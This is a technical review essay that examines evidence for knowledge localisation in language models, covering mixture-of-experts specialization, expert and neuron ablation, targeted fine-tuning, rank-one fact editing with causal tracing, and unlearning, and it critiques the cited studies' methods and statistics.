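Much of the gap comes from differences between the tests. Always answering "yes" would score 0.67 in Herbst and colleagues' test, where half the examples were positive, but only 0.26 in Lasy and colleagues' test, where 15% were. Herbst and colleagues also took their positive examples from texts where the expert's output was largest, while Lasy and colleagues used any text with a token routed to the expert. A description can therefore be accurate for the texts where an expert's output is largest and still miss most of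 the tokens the router sends it.

### Neurons inside the experts

An expert that handles a mix of inputs can still contain narrowly specialised neurons. Herbst and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to detect 58 properties of a token, such as being an adjective or part of a function call, from the activation of one or more neurons. Across 12 models, classifiers that used a single neuron did better when the neuron came from an expert than when it came from a dense layer. OLMoE beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. The advantage was largest in models that run a small share of their experts for each token, and smallest in Mixtral, which runs two of eight.

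The comparison favours experts in some ways. Herbst and colleagues reported the best result for each property, selected from about 1,050,000 neurons in OLMoE but only 352,256 in OLMo-7B. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it. If 90% of those tokens were adjectives, a classifier that always answered "adjective" would have an F1 score of 0.95 without using the neuron. Cammarata, by contrast, thinks that dense and mixture-of-experts models look similar.

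Toy models give a possible reason for narrower neurons. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) adapted Elhage and colleagues' networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, using either one dense network or 4, 10 or 20 experts. Features in different experts can't interfere if those experts never run together. The dense network packed the most features into each dimension, while the mixtures stayed close to one feature per dimension, and features shared dimensions less as the number of experts grew. Sharing was useful, though, because the dense network reconstructed its input with less error.

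Part of the trend might come from the measure, which is

(1/k) Σ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

where k experts run at a time, Wᵉ contains the feature directions of expert *e*, and m is its number of dimensions. Chaudhari and colleagues describe pₑ both as the probability that an expert runs and as its average routing weight. The probabilities add up to k, but the weights add up to one. Suppose five experts run and each has exactly one feature per dimension. The measure is 1 with probabilities but 0.2 with weights, so under the second definition it would fall as more experts run, even if they shared no less. Like Elhage and colleagues' first networks, these have no real neurons, so "monosemantic" in the paper means only that feature directions overlap less.

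The three studies are mostly compatible because they examine different things. Lasy and colleagues studied the router's choices, Chaudhari and colleagues the weights inside experts, and Herbst and colleagues both single neurons and the outputs of whole experts. An expert can receive tokens from unrelated subjects and process them with separate, narrow neurons. The studies' main disagreement is over whether most experts have one role that a short phrase can describe.

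Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found direct evidence of specialised neurons in mixed experts. For texts from one domain, such as medicine or mathematics, they scored each neuron by

I = ‖vⱼ‖ √(Σ (gₑmⱼ)²)

where the sum runs over all tokens. The score accounts for both routing and the length of the value vector, which Hong and colleagues' ranking ignores. In six models, the top 6.25% of neurons for two samples of the same domain overlapped by 58–74%, compared with 15–24% for different domains and about 6% by chance.

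Routing alone can't explain the overlap. If the samples had matched only in the number of top neurons in each expert, with the neurons themselves chosen at random, the overlap would have been 22 to 40 percentage points lower. Format also affected the overlap, since multiple-choice questions and ordinary text with similar content shared only about 35% of their top neurons. The PSS's switch between question formats could therefore affect its results for mixture-of-experts models too.

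### Removing experts and testing facts

Like the Titanic neuron, an expert that responds to medical texts does not necessarily store medical facts. In theory, experts could store facts. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) shows how such models can keep key–value associations in sparse circuits that each serve one task. *Memory Augmented Language Models through Mixture of Word Experts* (2023) tested the idea in a model designed to store knowledge in its experts, where the router assigned words to about 32,000 small experts. Switching off the experts for words in a knowledge-rich vocabulary lowered accuracy on TriviaQA trivia questions from 35.1% to 25.6%. The experts were also off during fine-tuning, so the model lost this accuracy even though it had a chance to adapt.

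In ordinary models, the most detailed test is by Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*. They asked the same factual question in up to 42 languages and looked for experts that the router used more when the model answered correctly than when it didn't. They left out the first and last layers, as well as experts that the router used heavily for many questions. They then switched off the experts they had found, about 20 of roughly 6,000, and asked again. The router could choose replacements. The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong:

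| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The second row is a control that Hong and colleagues' masking test lacks, and it suggests that the experts are fairly specific to the question. However, the router may rarely use another question's experts for this one, in which case switching them off would have little effect. A better control would switch off other experts that the router uses just as often for the same question. Bandarkar and colleagues also used the same translations to choose the experts and to test them, and the PSS has the same weakness.

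In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average of 16.7 experts per question contains about 12,800 neurons, so the result doesn't trace a fact to a few value vectors. The researchers didn't test other questions about the same subject, so the result also doesn't show whether the experts serve the whole subject. The method only works for facts that a model knows in some languages but not in others. Removing experts did much less damage when the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. Bandarkar and colleagues say that the experts could help to retrieve a fact without storing it.

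Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, compared experts active on the same prompt. They used causal tracing, restoring only one expert's contribution at the end of the prompt, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one recovered. They used 128 facts to choose the layer and expert, then tested that choice on 128 others.

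In layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert produced 51.4% of the recovery that came from restoring the whole layer, and more than other active experts did on average. Lu and colleagues considered only experts that were active for at least half of the first 128 facts, so this one can't be specialised for a single subject. Its contribution still depended on the fact, because inserting its contribution from a different fact gave no recovery. Any specialization for the subject would therefore have to be in the expert's neurons. In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active one, and only the pair the router selected stood out from other pairs.

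Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, tested a whole relation by blocking the ten experts that contained the most important neurons for questions about capitals. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, fell from 0.71 to 0.40 in Qwen1.5-MoE, from 1.00 to 0.76 in OLMoE and from 1.00 to 0.93 in Mixtral. (The paper's abstract gives OLMoE's loss as 76%, apparently by misreading the 0.76.) Qwen1.5-MoE also has a shared expert in each layer, and these shared experts contained about 75 of the 100 most important neurons. Blocking only the experts that the router chooses can therefore miss much of what a model uses to recall a fact.

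Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, removed individual neurons instead. They used 906 examples of 12 relations, including capitals and non-factual relations such as a word's first letter. When they masked the top 1% of feed-forward neurons, the right answer appeared among the model's top ten predictions about 35% less often in OLMoE and about 96% less often in the dense OLMo-7B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models distribute knowledge more widely than dense models do.

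The models differ in other ways, however. OLMoE was trained on twice as much text, from a different mix of sources. It also runs only an eighth of its experts for each token, so many of the masked neurons may have been idle on any given question. The same neurons were apparently masked for all 12 relations, in which case the test measures how much a model depends on its most important neurons overall, not how specialised they are.

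## What training, editing and erasing chosen vectors shows

A correlation across 20 models can't show whether specialization improves factual recall or merely accompanies other improvements. Hong and colleagues therefore ran training experiments and concluded that specialization plays a critical role in how efficiently a model uses stored knowledge. Other researchers have changed chosen weights to teach a model a task, rewrite a fact or erase a subject. All of these experiments depend on which weights the researchers changed, but a change can succeed in weights that never stored the original knowledge.

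### Four ways to train on the same texts

Hong and colleagues picked ten popular SpecWiki concepts at random and collected the top ten Google results for each, including its Wikipedia article. They continued training Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B on these texts and changed only value vectors, leaving all other weights frozen. They made four versions of each model by training:

- all value vectors
- only the most active ones
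- the complement, meaning all except the most active ones
- a random set of the same size as the most active set

The size of the most active set was an eighth of *k*, the share of vectors masked in the Parameter Specialization Score (PSS). Since *k* ranges from 10% to 50%, the set contained 1.25% to 6.25% of the vectors, or about 4,400 to 22,000 in Llama-2-7B. Hong and colleagues also tried a half, a quarter and a sixteenth of *k*, and settled on an eighth because it worked well.

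| Value vectors trained | Multiple-choice accuracy | Open-ended accuracy | PSS | Semantic entropy | Local intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama-2-7B* | | | | | |
| None | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 11.23 |
| All | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 11.12 |
| Most active | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 7.89 |
| Complement | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 11.12 |
| Random | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 11.07 |
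| *Qwen2-7B* | | | | | |
| None | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.124 | 0.56 | 9.78 |
| All | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.110 | 0.59 | 8.53 |
| Most active | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.133 | 0.39 | 6.92 |
| Complement | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.114 | 0.55 | 8.78 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.122 | 0.59 | 9.65 |

Training the most active vectors gave the best result in every column for both models. Training random vectors gave no improvement in accuracy.

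The PSS of 0.67 for the original Llama-2 is probably a misprint for 0.067, and the other four Llama-2 scores also seem to be ten times too high. If corrected, the original model would score about half as high as Qwen2, which fits the general pattern that less accurate models score lower.

### Two indirect measures of hallucination

The last two columns are meant to show how much a model hallucinates, or makes things up. Neither compares its answers with the truth.

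Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Researchers sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy of the groups' probabilities. If every answer to "Where did Maluma grow up?" means Medellín, the entropy is 0. If half mean Medellín and half mean Bogotá, it is 0.69. A model that always gives the wrong answer, Bogotá, also gets 0, so the measure misses errors that the model makes every time.

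Hong and colleagues' formula for semantic entropy averages log p over the groups without a minus sign, so it can't give the positive numbers in the table. Adding the minus sign would still leave every group with equal weight, however rare it is. An even split between two meanings would then score 0.69 and a 90–10 split 1.20, although a model with the 90–10 split is more consistent. Ordinary entropy, which weights each group by its probability, gives the 90–10 split 0.33.

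Local intrinsic dimension measures how many dimensions a model's activations occupy around a given point. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proposed using it to predict whether generated text is truthful. The estimate comes from the distances Q₁, Q₂, …, Q_T to a point's T nearest neighbours:

dimension = (T − 1) / Σ log(Q_T / Qⱼ), summed over j = 1 to T − 1

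On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within that distance. In a space with many dimensions, almost all the neighbours within a given distance are near the outer edge. Three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 therefore give an estimated dimension of about 1, while distances of 3.2, 3.6 and 4 give about 6.

Truthful answers tend to have a lower dimension. Hong and colleagues say this is because they are closer to the structure of natural language, while hallucinated answers mix the human prompt's patterns with the model's. But training on a narrow set of texts could also make activations more alike and lower the dimension without making the answers truer.

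The two measures conflict for two versions of Qwen2. When Hong and colleagues trained all of its value vectors or a random set of them, semantic entropy rose slightly, which would suggest more hallucination, but the dimension fell, which would suggest less. Open-ended accuracy, a more direct measure, rose from 0.63 to 0.67 with all vectors trained and stayed at 0.63 with the random set. When they trained the most active vectors, all three measures indicated less hallucination. The share of wrong open-ended answers fell by about a fifth in Qwen2, from 37% to 30%, and by a sixth in Llama-2.

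The table also gives the same entropy and dimension, with the same margins of error, for Llama-2 with all vectors trained and Llama-2 with the complement trained. The results may match exactly because the two sets of vectors are nearly the same, but the match could also be a copying mistake.

### Did specialization cause the improvement?

The test had only 100 questions, ten for each of ten concepts, so Qwen2's gain from 0.72 to 0.77 amounts to five more correct answers. If training corrected ten answers and made five others wrong, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The margins Hong and colleagues give for accuracy, ±0.1 to ±0.3, are all larger than the gains. However, the most active version came first in both models, which would have a 1 in 16 chance of happening if the four versions were equally good.

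The gains are also modest considering that the training texts included the Wikipedia articles the questions were based on. The best version of Qwen2 still got 23% of the multiple-choice questions wrong.

The changes in PSS are even less certain. Qwen2's score rose from 0.124 to 0.133, each with a margin of ±0.03. Part of that rise could come from the model's higher accuracy, which raises the maximum possible score. If masking removed the same share of the model's knowledge before and after training, the higher accuracy alone would raise PSS to 0.128.

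The rest could follow from how the experiment works. Hong and colleagues trained vectors that were highly active on the ten concepts, then calculated the PSS by masking vectors whose activity sets each concept apart. The two sets probably overlap heavily, so new facts about Lyon would be stored mostly in the vectors that Lyon's mask removes. When they trained the other vectors instead, the new facts went into those, and the PSS fell. The PSS would change this way whether or not specialization helps a model recall anything.

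Accuracy and specialization also moved in opposite directions in some versions. Training all of Qwen2's value vectors raised accuracy on both question formats while the PSS fell from 0.124 to 0.110, and Llama-2 showed the same pattern. These differences are as uncertain as the others, but they don't support the idea that better recall requires more specialization.

A simpler explanation is that the most active vectors learn faster. Let g be the gradient of the training error with respect to the layer's output M. The output is Σ mⱼvⱼ, so the gradient for one value vector is

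∂L/∂vⱼ = mⱼg

A training step of size η changes vⱼ by −ηmⱼg. On the same input, the model multiplies this change by mⱼ again, so the output changes by −ηmⱼ²g. A vector with a coefficient of 2 therefore contributes 400 times as much to the improvement as one with a coefficient of 0.1. Optimizers that even out step sizes, such as Adam, reduce the ratio to about 20. A random set contains mostly weakly active vectors, so training it may have achieved little only because those vectors had little influence on the output.

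Faster learning doesn't explain why training only the most active vectors worked better than training all of them. Hong and colleagues attribute this to putting similar knowledge into the same vectors, which they say suits the way the model retrieves it. Alternatively, training fewer weights may have done less damage to what the model already knew. Training an equal number of vectors that are highly active on all kinds of text would help separate these explanations, because those vectors would learn quickly but wouldn't be specific to the ten concepts.

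The training might not have made the vectors narrower, because Hong and colleagues appear to have chosen one set of vectors per model and trained it on all ten concepts. If so, each vector in the set received facts about ten subjects with little in common. The researchers also report no accuracy for the other 515 concepts, so it isn't clear how much the new facts interfered with the old ones.

### Training the weights that matter least

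Wang, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *LoKI*, recommend nearly the opposite. They wanted to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses existing abilities while it learns a new task. They looked for weights that contribute little to the model's general abilities and trained only those.

They scored weights with a variant of integrated gradients on 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU exam. For each question, they listed the lowest-scoring vectors in each layer. They then trained the vectors that appeared on these lists most often, taking the same number from every layer. The sample seems large enough, because 97.6% of the chosen vectors were the same when they used all of MMLU.

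However, LoKI's "knowledge vectors" aren't value vectors. A value vector contains one neuron's effect on every number in the running state, while a LoKI vector contains every neuron's effect on one of those numbers. In the toy example with Rome and Paris, the value vectors were (1, 2), (3, −1) and (0, 5), so the LoKI vectors would be (1, 3, 0) for the "Rome" score and (2, −1, 5) for "Paris". Training 30% of the LoKI vectors changes 30% of the numbers in every value vector, so the method can't confine a task to particular neurons. LoKI's success therefore doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues' result.

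Wang and colleagues tested the method on two tasks and measured forgetting with six general tests, including the trivia test TriviaQA. They compared the method with training all weights and with LoRA and DoRA, two common methods that learn a small correction to the weights.

| Model and new task | Training | TriviaQA | Average loss on the six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, calling software tools | None | 65.8% | – |
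| | LoRA | 64.6% | 16.1% |
| | DoRA | 64.0% | 4.9% |
| | LoKI, 30% of vectors | 65.5% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, ranking search results | None | 24.4% | – |
| | All weights | 4.7% | 84.1% |
| | DoRA | 19.3% | 12.2% |
| | LoKI, 30% of vectors | 20.1% | 0.5% |

LoKI learned the new tasks about as well as the alternatives and usually forgot less. But the small model lost some factual knowledge. Its TriviaQA score fell by about 18% of its original value, which the average doesn't show because a 24% gain on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, more than offset it.

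The low-scoring weights weren't spare, either. Wang and colleagues set 1% of the LoKI vectors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to zero, choosing either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring ones:

| Vectors set to zero | TriviaQA | GSM8K (mathematics) | HellaSwag | Average loss on the six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 84.5% | 73.9% | – |
| Highest-scoring 1% | 62.3% | 15.2% | 23.5% | 36.7% |
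| Lowest-scoring 1% | 62.1% | 57.9% | 73.8% | 11.4% |

The score distinguishes weights that matter a great deal for mathematics and common sense from weights that matter less. For trivia, however, removing the lowest-scoring vectors did as much damage as removing the highest-scoring ones. This could be partly because the method selects the smallest scores, which may be strongly negative instead of close to zero. Strengthening the contribution of a vector with a negative score would make the right answer less likely, so the vector still affects the answer.

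Much of LoKI's advantage seems to come from spreading the changes evenly over the layers. With 10% of the vectors trained, the small model's average loss was 8.9% with LoKI, 30.5% when Wang and colleagues chose the lowest-scoring vectors regardless of layer, and 39.0% when they chose the highest-scoring ones. They don't report results for random vectors spread evenly over the layers, so it's unclear how much the attribution scores contribute.

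Limiting the number of trained weights may be enough to reduce forgetting. *HFT* describes Half Fine-Tuning, which trains half of a model's weights and freezes the rest. This method reduced forgetting, and the paper interprets selecting which weights to train as a form of regularization, a constraint that keeps training from changing the model too much. This could also help explain why training a small set of vectors worked better than training all of them in Hong and colleagues' experiment.

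### Rewriting a fact with a rank-one edit

One can alter a single fact by calculating the necessary change to the weights instead of training on many texts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied rank-one model editing (ROME), which rewrites a fact by changing the value vectors of one feed-forward layer. The user supplies a prompt and a new answer, such as "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" and "Rome".

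Let M be the layer's current output for the prompt, and M* an output that would lead to the new answer. In the simplest form of the edit, each value vector becomes

vⱼ′ = vⱼ + (mⱼ / Σ mᵢ²)(M* − M)

The new vectors, weighted by their coefficients, sum to exactly M*. The edit has "rank one" because every value vector moves along the same direction, M* − M, by an amount that depends on that vector's coefficient.

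The toy example shows how this works. The coefficients were 2, −1 and 0, and the output M = (−1, 5) turned the state (2, 1) into (1, 6), so "Paris" won. An output of M* = (4, 0) would make "Rome" win instead:

| Neuron | Coefficient | Old value vector | Change | New value vector | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (1, 2) | (2, −2) | (3, 0) | (6, 0) |
| 2 | −1 | (3, −1) | (−1, 1) | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
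| 3 | 0 | (0, 5) | (0, 0) | (0, 5) | (0, 0) |

The contributions now add up to (4, 0), the new state is (6, 1), and "Rome" leads by 5. The edit changed every active neuron, so it could be made without knowing which one stored the fact. ROME selects a layer but spreads the change over many value vectors within it. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether individual vectors are specialised.

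The edit also affects other prompts. If a prompt activates only neuron 1, with a coefficient of 1, the layer added (1, 2) before the edit, which favours "Paris", and adds (3, 0) after it, which favours "Rome". ROME limits such side effects by using statistics from a large collection of text to steer the change, roughly, away from activity patterns that many subjects share.

### Editing away from the traced location

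ROME's designers chose the layer to edit with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name and then restores part of the model's original activity. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 before the noise and 0.001 after it. A layer's tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns when the layer's original output is restored. If the probability rises to 0.47, for instance, the effect is about 0.51. Hase and colleagues restored five neighbouring layers at a time, so the method locates a fact only roughly.

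Averaged over many facts, the effect is largest in early to middle layers, and ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers by default. But the layer with the largest effect varies widely from fact to fact. In Hase and colleagues' sample of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, many traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20.

If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, an edit at layer 6 should work best for facts that trace to layer 6. Hase and colleagues measured success with a rewrite score:

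(p* − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer before the edit and p* its probability afterwards. The score is 1 if the edit makes the model certain of the new answer. At layer 6, its correlation with the tracing effect was −0.13. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

They also compared how well the choice of layer and the tracing effect predict the rewrite score:

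| Used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect adds almost nothing to predictions of edit success. This is partly because ROME nearly always succeeded, which left little variation to predict. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. These high scores are also a reason to doubt that editing reveals where facts are stored, because an edit at any of layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21 and 25 could replace the answer, and a fact is unlikely to be stored separately in all of them.

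An edit can change a model's answer without erasing the stored fact, because every layer adds to the same running state. Suppose the layers up to layer 10 give "Paris" a lead of 5 points over "Rome". An edit in layer 20 can add 10 points to "Rome", so the model answers "Rome" even though everything that produced the lead for "Paris" is intact. An edit in layer 3 can instead change what later layers receive, so that they retrieve facts about a different city.

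Hase and colleagues also checked whether edits carry over to other wordings and leave facts about similar subjects unchanged. After an edit to "Paris is located in", for example, the model should give the new answer to "Paris is situated in" but still place Marseille in France. Their conclusion held with these measures and with other editing methods, models and datasets.

Rewriting a fact might be the wrong test of tracing, because replacing an answer is a different task from recovering it. The researchers therefore tried four variants, including erasing a fact and amplifying it. Tracing was most closely related to success in a variant called fact forcing, which adds noise to the subject and edits the model to give the right answer anyway. This closely resembles tracing. Even there, the choice of layer mattered much more than the tracing result, and always editing an early to middle layer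 still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

### Comparing chosen places with random ones

A successful edit would be better evidence that the edited location stores a fact if the same edit failed everywhere else. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that even this comparison can mislead. They studied an earlier method for making the answers of Alpaca-7B, a model based on Llama-7B, more truthful. The method selects the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose activity best distinguishes truthful answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output.

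Wang and Veitch first applied this method to 16 random sets of heads. The random sets did much worse than the selected heads, and many had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Most researchers would take that as strong evidence that the selected heads are special.

Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the attention heads, but so did many of the random sets. The original method calculates its vectors from the same activity that it uses to select heads, so it probably gave random heads poor edits. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five were as effective alone, and none of the five would have looked promising by the original method.

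Truthfulness is a broad tendency, and attention heads are much larger than neurons, so a fact about Lyon might be more localized. But the problem with the comparison still applies to Hong and colleagues' experiment, where random value vectors started with small coefficients and learned slowly. A fair comparison would require tuning the learning rate and length of training separately for the random vectors and the most active ones. If the random vectors then performed as well, the most active ones would only have had the advantage of learning faster. In Wang and Veitch's study, the selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, so the selection may not have been entirely arbitrary.

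Changing an answer by editing a component proves that the component can influence the answer, but not that it stored the old answer, that the old answer is gone, or that editing other components would have worked less well. A failed edit is also ambiguous, because the edit may have been poor or backup neurons may have restored the answer.

### Erasing a concept

Erasing knowledge is a stricter test than rewriting it, because the model must not be able to produce the old answer in some other way. Researchers call attempts to remove knowledge from a trained model "unlearning", and usually judge them by whether the model still answers questions about the subject.

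Hong, Yu and colleagues also checked the weights, using the "concept vectors" they had located by vocabulary projection. They found existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly kept the model from using them. Damaging the vectors directly removed more of the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. Hong and colleagues cite this work as support for treating value vectors as units of storage.

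Unlearning can stop a neuron from activating on the usual prompts while leaving its value vector unchanged. In the toy example, neuron 1 has the gate vector (1, 0), the input vector (0, 1) and the value vector (1, 2), which favours "Paris". Suppose unlearning reverses the gate vector to (−1, 0). For the state (2, 1), the gate product is now −2, so the coefficient is zero and the neuron adds nothing. But for the state (−2, 1), the gate product is 2 and the coefficient is 2, so the neuron adds (2, 4) and favours "Paris" again. An unusual prompt might produce such a state and bring back an answer that seemed to have been erased.

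This is better evidence for storage in value vectors than a successful rewrite, because damaging the vectors should have left more of the knowledge intact if it had been stored elsewhere. However, Hong, Yu and colleagues chose vectors whose projections were clearly about a concept, so their results may not hold for obscure subjects or for knowledge spread over many unreadable vectors. A projection that still lists words about a concept also doesn't prove that the model can answer questions about it. The words might reflect a general theme, like that of the Titanic neuron, without any of the specific facts.

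Erasure also needs to be judged by what else disappears, including knowledge of related subjects, which the PSS doesn't test.

### Confining new knowledge to chosen weights

Training avoids part of the problem because researchers can decide in advance where new information goes. Hong and colleagues froze everything except the most active value vectors, so anything the model learned had to be in those vectors. Restoring the vectors' old values would completely remove what the model had learned.

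Even when training changes only the chosen vectors, the new answer can depend on weights that never changed. Suppose "Medellín" needs a score above 4 to beat "Bogotá". Frozen neurons contribute 3, and training raises the chosen vectors' contribution from 0 to 2. The trained vectors account for all of the improvement but only two of the five points. Masking either group would leave the score below 4, and the model would lose the new answer.

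Training confined to chosen weights also can't show where a model would have stored a fact by itself. With LoKI, models learned new tasks in weights selected for being unimportant, and Hong and colleagues' models learned a little about the ten concepts even when the most active vectors were frozen. Networks can evidently store new information in many places, so where ordinary training stores it has to be measured separately.

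But confining training to chosen vectors could test the causal claim more directly than the four versions did. One could take 20,000 value vectors that are equally active on all ten concepts and divide them into ten groups of 2,000. In one version of the model, texts about each concept would train only that concept's group. In the other, they would train 2,000 vectors drawn at random from all ten groups, so each concept would still use 2,000 vectors but share them with the others. Both versions would train until they were equally accurate on the same practice questions.

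The two versions would then differ mainly in how narrowly their vectors are specialized. If specialization helps a model use its knowledge, the version with separate groups should do better on new questions about the ten concepts and lose less of what it knew about other subjects. If both versions did equally well, the gains in Hong and colleagues' experiment would more likely have come from training highly active vectors or from changing fewer weights.
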